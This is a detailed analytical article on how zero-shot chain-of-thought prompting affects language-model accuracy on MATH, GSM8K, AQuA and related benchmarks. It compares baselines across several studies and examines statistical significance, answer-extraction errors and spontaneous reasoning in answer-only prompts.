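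The model also has to get the steps right. Llama 2 7B could not do that on MATH and gained almost nothing, and a stronger model could fail in the same way on a hard enough subject. When the difficulty is finding the right idea, as it often is in geometry, the GSM8K results give no reason to expect that writing out the steps will help.

The proofs don't show which subjects gain most from written steps, because they concern problems that grow without limit. Linear equations are hard to solve in one pass when there are enough unknowns, but a competition problem usually has two or three. The explanation better predicts differences between problems within a subject, where the gain should grow with the number of dependent steps until the model starts making mistakes in them.

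## Seven subjects of competition mathematics, twenty models

Khan and colleagues tested five closed and fifteen open-weight models on all 5,000 MATH test problems, with and without "Let's think step by step", and published the accuracy in each of the seven subjects. Their results can't be used to test the prediction that written steps help most in subjects with many dependent calculations, because the models could also write steps without the phrase. For fourteen of the twenty models, the overall effect of the phrase was too small to distinguish from chance.

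The closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The open ones come from Microsoft, Alibaba, Google, Mistral, IBM and Meta and have between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem once per prompt, with greedy decoding.

The question-only baseline prompt was the problem followed by "Answer:", and the other prompt added the trigger phrase after that. For MATH, the researchers also told the models what format to use for the final answer, to make marking easier.

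The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models. In each cell, the baseline comes before the arrow and the score with the phrase after it.

| Model | Algebra | Counting and probability | Geometry | Intermediate algebra | Number theory | Prealgebra | Precalculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 → 87.9 | 79.7 → 81.0 | 71.0 → 69.7 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 91.3 → 90.2 | 83.0 → 83.8 | 63.7 → 65.8 |
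| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.9 → 86.9 | 70.7 → 70.5 | 61.2 → 60.5 | 65.0 → 66.7 | 85.2 → 84.1 | 78.3 → 78.9 | 56.8 → 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 86.9 | 69.8 → 70.9 | 58.7 → 57.8 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 79.4 → 79.1 | 80.0 → 81.1 | 54.0 → 52.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 → 84.9 | 67.1 → 64.6 | 54.7 → 57.0 | 51.9 → 52.4 | 78.9 → 78.5 | 78.4 → 80.3 | 49.1 → 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.1 → 85.7 | 66.0 → 65.2 | 52.4 → 55.7 | 16.1 → 15.2 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 73.6 → 72.4 | 19.6 → 20.3 |
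| Granite 3.2 8B | 62.9 → 59.4 | 38.2 → 34.4 | 34.0 → 31.1 | 24.3 → 23.5 | 39.8 → 35.9 | 59.4 → 56.5 | 28.9 → 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5 → 82.1 | 60.1 → 58.0 | 54.5 → 50.5 | 50.6 → 47.5 | 68.3 → 65.7 | 75.2 → 74.2 | 49.8 → 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.1 → 57.3 | 23.0 → 32.1 | 19.2 → 28.2 | 14.6 → 19.2 | 27.0 → 35.9 | 40.1 → 54.5 | 15.8 → 25.3 |

For most of these models, accuracy depends far more on the subject than on the phrase. GPT-4.1 solved 91% of the number theory problems and 64% of the precalculus problems, while the phrase changed its score in each subject by at most about 2 points.

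### From percentages to problems

Multiplying each percentage by the number of problems in the subject gives the number solved. In algebra, for example, GPT-4.1 solved 1,046 of 1,187 problems (88.12%) without the phrase and 1,043 (87.87%) with it. The next table shows how many more problems each closed model solved with the phrase than without it.

| Model | Algebra | Counting and probability | Geometry | Intermediate algebra | Number theory | Prealgebra | Precalculus | All |
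|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −3 | +6 | −6 | +3 | −6 | +7 | +11 | +12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6 | −2 | +9 | −10 | +2 | −9 | −12 | −16 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +11 | −1 | −3 | +15 | −6 | +5 | +29 | +50 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | +5 | −4 | −15 | −2 | +9 | −8 | −23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | −12 | +11 | +4 | −2 | +16 | +3 | +20 |

No subject's score moved in the same direction for all five models. Number theory and prealgebra came closest. With the phrase, four models solved a few fewer number theory problems and a few more prealgebra problems, but GPT-4.1 mini did the opposite in both. Across the five models, the phrase led to 28 more correct answers in 4,355 prealgebra attempts and 14 fewer in 2,700 number theory attempts.

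Khan and colleagues did not publish totals for the whole benchmark. Adding the subject counts gives them.

| Model | Access | Solved, question only | Solved, with phrase | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 3,977 | 3,989 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 4,177 | 4,161 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | closed | 3,687 | 3,737 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 3,592 | 3,569 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 3,434 | 3,454 | +0.4 |
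| Phi-4 14B | open | 3,637 | 3,638 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | open | 3,451 | 3,410 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 2,834 | 2,826 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | open | 1,687 | 1,785 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | open | 2,111 | 2,107 | −0.1 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | open | 2,200 | 2,070 | −2.6 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | open | 2,685 | 2,835 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 2,194 | 2,201 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | open | 300 | 316 | +0.3 |
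| Qwen 2.5 7B | open | 3,302 | 3,192 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 1,378 | 1,947 | +11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | open | 2,649 | 2,656 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | open | 873 | 808 | −1.3 |
| Granite 3.2 2B | open | about 956 | about 1,305 | +7.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | open | 2,016 | 2,089 | +1.5 |

The totals for Granite 3.2 2B are approximate because three of its published percentages don't correspond to any whole number of problems. The original table labels both of its last two rows "Granite3.2-2b", but the order of the models elsewhere in the paper suggests that the second is Granite 3.3.

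### Six problems in counting and probability

GPT-4.1's score in counting and probability rose from 79.75% to 81.01%, a gain of 1.26 points, or six problems out of 474.

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. For the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each on *n* problems, the usual formula is

**standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )**

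For accuracies of 0.7975 and 0.8101 on 474 problems, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, twice the gain. A 95% interval runs from about −3.8 to +6.3 points, so the data are compatible with the phrase helping noticeably, doing nothing or doing some harm. The largest change on any subject in a closed model is GPT-4.1 nano solving 29 more precalculus problems, which is 1.8 standard errors. Across 35 comparisons, each for one model on one subject, chance alone would produce two or three changes that large.

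The formula assumes that the two scores come from separate sets of problems. Here they come from the same 474, which usually makes the true uncertainty smaller, since hard problems tend to stay unsolved and easy ones solved under both prompts. A paired test such as McNemar's accounts for this by using only the problems whose verdict changed between prompts. If the phrase had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely.

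The published percentages show only that the phrase corrected six more answers than it spoiled. They don't show how many it corrected, and the result of the test depends on that. These are three of the possibilities:

| Corrected by the phrase | Spoiled by the phrase | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 15 | 9 | 31% |

A gain of six problems would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the phrase turned no correct answers wrong. Across the whole benchmark, if the phrase changed whether GPT-4.1 was right on 200 of the 5,000 problems, chance alone would typically shift its total score by about 14 problems in either direction. The observed shift was 12.

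A paired test requires knowing whether each answer was correct under both prompts. Khan and colleagues released their code and results, so a reader could run the test if the release includes the individual answers. They acknowledge that they ran no such tests and advise against treating single-digit improvements on small datasets as proof that a method is better.

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.5 to 1.0 points for a change on all 5,000 problems, depending on the model. The scores of six models, all open, changed by more than two standard errors. Llama 3.2 3B, Granite 3.2 2B, Granite 3.3 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B improved, and Granite 3.2 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B got worse.

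### GPT-4.1's loss on AQuA

The same study also covers GSM8K and the 254 multiple-choice algebra problems of AQuA, with the same question-only baseline but no added format instruction. On GSM8K, the phrase changed the closed models' scores by between −2.1 and +0.5 points. The open models' changes ranged from −1.0 for Gemma 3 12B to +8.1 for Mistral 7B, with a median of +1.0.

On AQuA, GPT-4.1 fell from 80.3% to 67.7%, a loss of 32 problems. The drop is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It also seems unlikely that the phrase made the model worse at algebra, because with the phrase it solved two more GSM8K problems and only three fewer algebra problems on MATH. The other four closed models changed by between −11 and +5 problems on AQuA.

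Answer extraction is a more likely cause. The marking program took the first token that fitted the dataset's answer type, which on AQuA is a capital letter from A to E. A longer solution contains more letters that the program could mistake for the answer, such as a variable named A or an option that the model discusses and rejects.

The paper's description of the rule can't be complete, though. Applied literally to GSM8K, the rule would nearly always pick a number from the restated problem, and scores would be close to zero. The researchers also mention cues such as "The answer is" and a backward scan through the reply, but they don't explain exactly how these work together.

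GSM8K scores point to the same weakness. GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 14B all scored between 86.8% and 89.2% in the baseline. GPT-4o scored 89.1% here, but 95.8% with written steps when Sprague and colleagues tested it in 2024. The similar upper limit for such different models suggests that the program failed to credit some correct answers.

### Did the open models gain more?

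On average, the open models gained 1.2 points on MATH and the closed models 0.2. The open models' average gain came entirely from Llama 3.2 3B and Granite 3.2 2B, as the other thirteen averaged 0.0. The median gain was 0.1 points for open models and 0.2 for closed ones.

The effect of the phrase varies more with a model's size than with whether the model is open. The ten open models with 7 billion parameters or more had an average change of 0.0, close to that of OpenAI's models. The five with 2 or 3 billion averaged +3.7, though Qwen 2.5 3B barely changed and Gemma 2 2B got worse. Results also differ between models of the same size from one developer. IBM's Granite 3.2 8B solved 130 fewer problems with the phrase, while its successor, Granite 3.3 8B, solved 150 more.

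The gains by subject also depend on two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Granite 3.2 2B. Open models gained an average of 2.2 points in algebra, 2.4 in prealgebra, and less than 0.7 in each of the other subjects. Without those two models, the average gain falls to 0.1 points in algebra and 0.7 in prealgebra.

With the chain-of-thought phrase, Llama 3.2 3B improved in every subject, most of all in algebra, where it solved 216 more problems. It gained only 2.1 points on GSM8K and lost 4.3 on AQuA, which suggests that it does not need the phrase in order to reason. Only the MATH prompts included the format instruction, which may have led this small model to give a bare answer when the phrase was absent.

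The study also didn't compare open and closed models under controlled conditions. Its largest open model has 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models. The researchers ran the open models compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

Two of the open models may not have been instruction-tuned. The main text lists Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as instruction-tuned, but the appendix gives them a "text" tag, which marks base models in Ollama, the software that ran them. A base model may not treat the phrase as a request. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) left base models out of its tests on GSM8K and MATH because they often repeated themselves or ignored instructions.

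Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) gives scores that help check the label. Gemma 2 2B scored 25.0% on GSM8K as a base model and 62.6% after instruction tuning, so Khan and colleagues' baseline score of 61.6% fits the tuned model. On MATH, however, their 17.5% is closer to the base model's 16.4% than to the tuned model's 27.2%, so the label remains in doubt.

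Gemma 3 12B had the strangest result in the study, solving 86.1% of the algebra problems but 16.1% of the intermediate algebra problems. Qwen 2.5 14B did equally well in algebra and solved 54.9% in intermediate algebra. The gap between the models was similar in precalculus, where Gemma solved 19.6% and Qwen 55.1%. Google reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B scores 83.8% on MATH and the 4B version 75.6%, while the figures from Khan and colleagues work out to 56.7% for the 12B model.

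Compression alone is unlikely to lower a model's overall score by 27 points without also lowering its algebra score. Many answers in intermediate algebra and precalculus are expressions or intervals instead of single numbers, so a program that misread Gemma's notation would lower its scores most in those subjects. A limit on reply length could also have cut off longer solutions, because the researchers left most settings at their defaults. Either fault would affect both prompts, so Gemma's measured change of −0.2 points is weak evidence of how the phrase affects its accuracy.

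The baseline explains much more than any of these details. Four models appear in both this study and the 2024 one by Sprague and colleagues. In the 2024 study, open models gained an average of 27.7 points and closed models 27.6 over a baseline that asked for the answer alone. The table compares accuracy on MATH.

| Model | 2024, answer only (%) | 2024, with steps (%) | Gain (points) | 2026, question only (%) | 2026, with phrase (%) | Gain (points) |
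|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 73.3 | +38.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3 | 69.6 | +45.3 | 68.7 | 69.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 47.2 | +33.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1 | 45.6 | +26.5 | 42.2 | 42.1 | −0.1 |

Each model's score with a step-by-step prompt differs by at most 4 points between the two studies, but the gain from that prompt differs by 27 to 45 points. The likely reason is spontaneous reasoning, which Ariel and colleagues measured directly. These models probably wrote out the steps even when given only the question.

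### Expert roles

Khan and colleagues were mainly interested in a longer prompt that also gives the model a role, such as "You are an expert Mathematician". They tried eight roles, including physician, literacy specialist and polymath, placing each before the question, after it or split around it. Running every combination on every model would have cost too much, so for each open model and dataset they used two roles from the list, chosen by asking the model the same question 100 times. They tested all 24 combinations on the main datasets with the three smaller OpenAI models.

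The paper reports an improvement of up to 44 points. Gemma 3 12B made that gain on AQuA, scoring 23.2% with the trigger phrase and 67.3% when prompted to act as an expert software developer. AQuA questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to chance, but a model that solves 85% of GSM8K should do better than that on algebra word problems. The role probably changed how Gemma wrote its answer, so that the scoring program could read it.

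The comparison also favours the role prompts because the main results include only the best combination for each model and dataset. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini's role prompts averaged 86.5%, below both the phrase (87.0%) and the bare question (89.2%), but the main results give only the highest of the 24 scores, 87.8%. On MATH, the selected role prompt beat both other prompts in 22 of the closed models' 35 subject results.

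The roles that work aren't always the ones that fit the task. For GPT-4o mini on AQuA, the literacy specialist was best, at 78.7%, and the mathematician was worst, at 62.6% when the role came after the question. A politician scored 79.5% and a poet 20.1%, again the rate expected from guessing. Role prompts still helped this model on AQuA on average, with 73.4% against 69.3% for the phrase. Placement alone changed GPT-4.1's AQuA score as a literacy specialist by 21 points, from 82.7% when the role came first to 61.4% when it was split around the question. This is another sign that the program had trouble reading AQuA answers.

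### An earlier breakdown by concept

In *ConceptMath*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided school mathematics much more finely than MATH's seven subjects, into 214 concepts with about 20 problems each (4,011 in total). They recruited four teachers to draw up separate lists of concepts for elementary and middle school, in English and in Chinese. They tested two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 17 open ones.

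Their baseline was a zero-shot prompt that did not ask for reasoning. They describe it only as a test without worked examples, so the models may still have written out their reasoning. The table gives the gain in points from a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt for six of the models.

| Model | Access | English, elementary | English, middle | Chinese, elementary | Chinese, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
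| GPT-3.5 | closed | +6.6 | +6.2 | −3.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | closed | +3.4 | +5.6 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-14B | open | +18.8 | +21.1 | +37.0 | +35.4 |
| Qwen-72B | open | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.5 | −5.9 |
| MAmmoTH-13B | open | −8.9 | −8.7 | +11.0 | +15.1 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | open | +4.2 | +2.9 | −2.0 | −3.3 |

The closed models gained an average of 3.1 points over the four sets, and the open models gained 4.1. As in the 2026 study, a few open models account for much of the open models' average gain. Qwen-14B gained 28 points while the larger Qwen-72B lost 4, and without Qwen-14B the open average falls to 2.6.

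Wu and colleagues found that some open models did better without the prompt and offered two explanations. The models might be too weak to reason in steps, or their developers might already have trained them on chains of thought. Qwen-72B was the best open model in the study, so weakness can't explain why it did worse with the prompt. The second explanation fits better, and it would also explain why the prompt helped 2026 models so little.

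The concept charts can't show which concepts benefit from step-by-step prompting, because they use only the zero-shot baseline. Gains per concept would be hard to measure anyway, since each concept has only 20 problems and one changed answer changes the score by 5 points.

### GPT-4o on 56 subtopics

Vats, Min and colleagues (2026) break down the gain more finely in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on 500 computer-generated problems from each of 56 subtopics in the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset.

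The baseline prompt told GPT-4o to solve the problem internally and return only the final answer, and gave seven formatting rules. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step working and had similar rules. It also contained a solved equation as an example of the format, so it was not strictly zero-shot.

Accuracy rose 10.2 points, from 28.8% to 39.0%, but 13 subtopics scored exactly 0% with chain of thought. The last column of the table excludes them.

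| Area | Subtopics | Marked 0% with steps | Requested baseline (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) | Gain without the zeros (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8 | 1 | 15.3 | 48.4 | +33.1 | +40.1 |
| Measurement | 2 | 0 | 36.9 | 66.7 | +29.8 | +29.8 |
| Polynomials | 8 | 4 | 12.4 | 30.7 | +18.3 | +48.3 |
| Arithmetic | 9 | 0 | 35.0 | 49.3 | +14.3 | +14.3 |
| Numbers | 17 | 6 | 33.1 | 46.8 | +13.7 | +42.8 |
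| Probability | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Calculus | 2 | 0 | 15.9 | 15.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Comparison | 8 | 2 | 50.4 | 17.9 | −32.5 | −27.2 |
| **All** | **56** | **13** | **28.8** | **39.0** | **+10.2** | **+22.5** |

The scores of zero almost certainly arose because the marking program failed to match the replies to the official answers. Four of the 13 subtopics ask a total of 2,000 true-or-false questions about primes and factors. Guessing would get about half of them right, and a model could get every one wrong only by knowing the answers. Vats and colleagues instead conclude that written reasoning interferes with judgements such as whether a number is prime, and that sorting may need "holistic processing".

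Their follow-up experiment supports this. They tested three prompts on six subtopics with poor baseline scores: a simple prompt without formatting rules, one that allowed no reasoning and one that encouraged full reasoning. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests about 50 problems per subtopic. The last column gives the chain-of-thought score from the main experiment.

| Subtopic | Simple prompt (%) | No reasoning (%) | Full reasoning (%) | Main experiment, with steps (%) |
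|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots of polynomials | 24 | 6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Formula for a sequence | 60 | 36 | 50 | 0.0 |
| Chains of multiplication and division | 74 | 14 | 56 | 34.6 |
| Simplifying square roots | 46 | 2 | 52 | 8.2 |
| Sorting, with extra steps | 2 | 28 | 76 | 0.0 |
| Converting between number bases | 78 | 8 | 62 | 39.0 |

GPT-4o can sort with written reasoning, since it got 76% right on a subtopic where it got 0% in the main experiment. Its accuracy was higher on all six subtopics with full reasoning here than with steps in the main experiment, so the losses in the comparison area are not good evidence that chain of thought harms sorting or ranking.

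The experiment also reproduces, within one model, the disagreement between the 2024 and 2026 results on MATH. Full reasoning beat the no-reasoning prompt by an average of 37 points. It beat the simple prompt, the closest thing here to a question-only baseline, by only 5 points on average and lost to it on four of the six subtopics. The average is positive only because of sorting, where the simple prompt scored 2%, far below the 28% that GPT-4o scored without reasoning. It is implausible that GPT-4o sorts better when it isn't allowed to reason. The simple prompt had no rules about how to write a list, so those answers may well have been correct but in a form that the program didn't accept.

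## Models that reason when asked only for the answer

Khan and colleagues found that the trigger phrase added almost nothing to the scores of OpenAI's models on MATH, but their question-only baseline left the models free to reason without it. Ariel and colleagues measured the extent of this spontaneous reasoning by running the requested and forced baselines on the same models and questions. On MATH-500, "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Alibaba's closed model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one.

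In 16 of the 20 earlier published comparisons that the researchers examined, the baseline let the model write out its reasoning.

### Three conditions and 24 templates

The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight, instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. All 29 answered GSM8K and the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and 28 answered BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The researchers saved a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings on fresh data after they finished the other analyses. Its questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen4-Max and six other open models, the largest with 675 billion parameters.

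Every model answered under three conditions: the trigger phrase, the requested baseline and the forced baseline. The forced baseline limited answers to 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. Any built-in reasoning mode was turned off.

Each condition used 24 prompt templates drawn at random from a larger bank. The templates differ in wording and separators but keep the question and answer format the same. Averaging over them prevents one unusual prompt from determining a result.

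### How often the answers ran long

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and write *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Across the panel, *w* averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer may only restate the question. To find out how many contained reasoning, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers without telling it which model wrote each one or what the correct answer was. Claude looked for at least one step that the question doesn't state, such as a calculation. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% of those on MATH-500, and at most 1% of the short answers. Multiplying these shares by *w* suggests that a little over a quarter of all requested answers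 in mathematics contained written reasoning. Two people also labelled 150 of these answers. Claude agreed with one 84% of the time and the other 85%, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain of thought from the same models on the same questions. With all answers pooled, the long answers gained about 70% as much accuracy over forced answers as chain of thought did, but in the median model the figure was only 47%. Short requested answers scored 24.3%, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

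Models also tended to write more on harder questions, so spontaneous reasoning is most common where a forced answer is most likely to be wrong. The researchers measured a question's difficulty for each model by the rest of the panel's error rate on it under the forced baseline. Every 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by 11% on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Qwen4-Max

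Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks in all three conditions. When asked for only the final answer, it gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems. Claude read 80 of its long answers to mathematics questions, and every one contained a reasoning step.

The gains of 2.7 and 16.0 points were measured on all 398 MATH-500 problems under eight templates. Their 95% intervals, 1.5 to 3.9 and 12.5 to 19.5, are far apart. The table gives accuracy on only 100 questions per benchmark, which Qwen4-Max answered under every template.

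| Benchmark | Long requested answers (%) | Requested baseline (%) | Forced baseline (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain over requested (points) | Gain over forced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | +1.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | +3.3 | +15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

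Even compared with forced answers, chain of thought raised the model's MATH-500 score by only 15 points, while the panel's median gain was 43.6. But the model scored 83.9% without writing out any reasoning, so it could gain at most 16.1 points, and chain of thought removed about 93% of its errors. Some of its forced-answer accuracy may come from memory, since MATH-500 has been public for years and an earlier Qwen model could reconstruct over half of its problems.

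A very accurate model can therefore gain little from chain-of-thought prompting because it already reasons in the baseline and because it gets most problems right without reasoning. Both effects may explain the near-zero gains of other closed models, but Qwen4-Max is the only closed model in this experiment, so the results can't show how common either effect is.

### Correcting a gain for long answers

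Counting long answers gives a way to estimate what a forced-baseline gain would have been under the requested baseline. Suppose that a model's long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought (C) and its short ones as accurate as forced answers (F). Then requested accuracy (R) is a mixture of the two:

**R = wC + (1 − w)F**

Subtracting both sides from C gives

**C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)**

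Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. If a model never writes a long answer, *w* is 0 and the two gains are equal. If it always does, *w* is 1 and the gain over the requested baseline should be 0.

Here is the calculation for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model with 552 billion parameters, on MATH-500:

1. Of its requested answers, 38.5% were long, so *w* is 0.385 and 1 − *w* is 0.615.
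2. It scored 97.0% with chain of thought and 56.6% when forced, a gain of 40.4 points.
3. The corrected gain is 0.615 × 40.4, or 24.8 points.
4. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 25.5 points, so the estimate is 0.7 points too low.

For Qwen4-Max on the 398 problems, the corrected gain is 3.4 points, compared with a measured gain of 2.7. The next table shows the same calculation for the six additional open models on MATH-500. These scores use the looser marking rule, which also accepts correct answers in the wrong format.

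| Model | *w* (%) | Gain over forced (points) | Corrected gain (points) | Measured gain over requested (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.2 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 38.5 | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 | 42.9 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.0 | 59.4 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.7 | 37.4 | 37.1 | 47.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.1 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 51.6 |

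The correction is within 1.5 points for three models and off by 7 to 14 points for the others. For Ministral 3 14B, the formula assumes that long answers raised requested accuracy by 19.5 points, but they raised it by 5.6, probably because many of them contained little reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote almost no long answers, so its error must have another source. Its short requested answers were less accurate than its forced ones, but the formula treats the two as equally accurate.

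### One pair of models in five

The last table also shows that the baseline can change which model seems to benefit more. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash gained 3 points more than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B when the baseline was forced answers, but 21.5 points less when it was requested answers.

Ariel and colleagues checked all 406 pairs of models in the panel for such reversals. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed the order of 83 pairs on GSM8K (20%) and 84 on MATH-500 (21%). On BIG-Bench Hard, with 28 models, it reversed 68 of 378 (18%). The two baselines therefore order most pairs the same way, whereas two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half.

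Near-ties explain only some of the reversals. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order. Prompt noise doesn't explain the reversals either, since switching between two random templates under the same baseline changed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs.

Long answers seem to be the main cause of the gap between requested and forced accuracy. The gap ranged from −14 to +50 points across the panel on MATH-500, and long answers accounted for 83% of its variance between models on MATH-500 and 92% on GSM8K. Ranking the models by corrected gains instead of forced-baseline gains cut disagreements with the requested baseline from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

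Among the six additional models, the baselines disagreed on 9 of 45 pairs across the three main benchmarks. Size did not predict how often they wrote long answers. On GSM8K, *w* was 41% for Llama 3.1 70B, 27% for the 8B version, and close to zero for Mistral Large 3, the biggest model in the study.

### Whether larger and stronger models gain more

In 2022, Wei's and Kojima's groups reported that chain of thought helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues retested this on eight model series, each made up of different-sized models from one developer and generation. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced baseline, and on GSM8K in four and three, respectively. The claim mostly holds on BIG-Bench Hard,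 but in mathematics it depends on the baseline.

They also tested whether more accurate models gain more from chain of thought, by fitting a line to the models' gains against their accuracy in the same baseline. On MATH-500, a model that was 10 points more accurate in the forced baseline gained about 10.7 points more. In the requested baseline, a model with the same advantage gained only 0.3 points more. On GSM8K, the two lines sloped in opposite directions, though neither slope differed clearly from zero.

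Part of this contrast comes from measuring ability in two different ways, because requested accuracy is higher for models that reason spontaneously. The researchers repeated the test with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Stronger models then gained more under both baselines. Gains still rose less steeply with ability under the requested baseline, but on GSM8K and MATH-500 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The baseline clearly changes which individual models seem to gain most, but the evidence that it hides a general advantage of stronger models in mathematics is weaker.

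### Rewording the request

The requested baseline depends on the wording of the sentence that asks for the final answer. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of that sentence and reran both mathematics benchmarks with each. For every model whose *w* changed by at least 20 percentage points between versions (13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), requested accuracy rose with *w*, while forced accuracy stayed flat. Averaged over the panel, requested accuracy on GSM8K was 6.8 to 17.8 points above forced accuracy, depending on the version.

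The next table shows how often changing one part of the prompt reversed which of two models gained more.

| Change | GSM8K, pairs reversed (%) | MATH-500, pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request, requested baseline | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Wording of the request, forced baseline | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wording of the trigger phrase, requested baseline | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The sentence used in the baseline prompt affected comparisons between models about five to eight times as much as the trigger phrase, which researchers had spent years trying to improve.

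When the prompt didn't mention working, every model answered GSM8K questions at length. Switching between this baseline and the forced one reversed the order of 49.8% of pairs, about the share expected from two unrelated rankings. A gain over a question-only baseline may therefore be almost useless for measuring how much a model depends on written steps. When the prompt was "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances.", a third of the answers were still long.

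Examples with bare answers were more effective. Five GSM8K questions, each followed only by its answer, cut *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. These examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline, probably because they removed most of the spontaneous reasoning. They raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the forced baseline, which had no spontaneous reasoning to remove. The few-shot baseline that Wei and colleagues used in 2022 also contained examples with bare answers, so it may be closer to a forced baseline than its wording suggests.

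### "Without any reasoning"

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with a built-in reasoning setting, including the closed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They turned the setting off, or to its minimum for Gemini, and compared two prompts. One contained only the question and a request to box the answer, which is close to a question-only baseline. The other added "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning," making it a requested baseline.

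GPT-5.5 then judged whether each reply contained an inference, such as a calculation or a deduction. On GSM8K and MATH, it found one in 99.7% of the replies to the question-only prompt, so the models almost always wrote out steps even with built-in reasoning turned off. With the stricter prompt, the share was still 62.0%. Two smaller Qwen3 models supplied about 61% of the replies to the stricter prompt because they were tested on the full benchmarks and the other four on samples, so the 62.0% is weighted toward those two models.

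The next table shows how often each model gave a bare answer to the stricter prompt and how its accuracy changed from the question-only prompt.

| Model | Access | GSM8K, bare answers (%) | GSM8K, change in accuracy (points) | MATH, bare answers (%) | MATH, change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | open | 0.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 93.2 | −49.0 | 26.8 | −6.2 |
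| Qwen3-235B | open | 0.5 | +0.9 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 86.8 | −25.1 | 60.9 | −16.9 |
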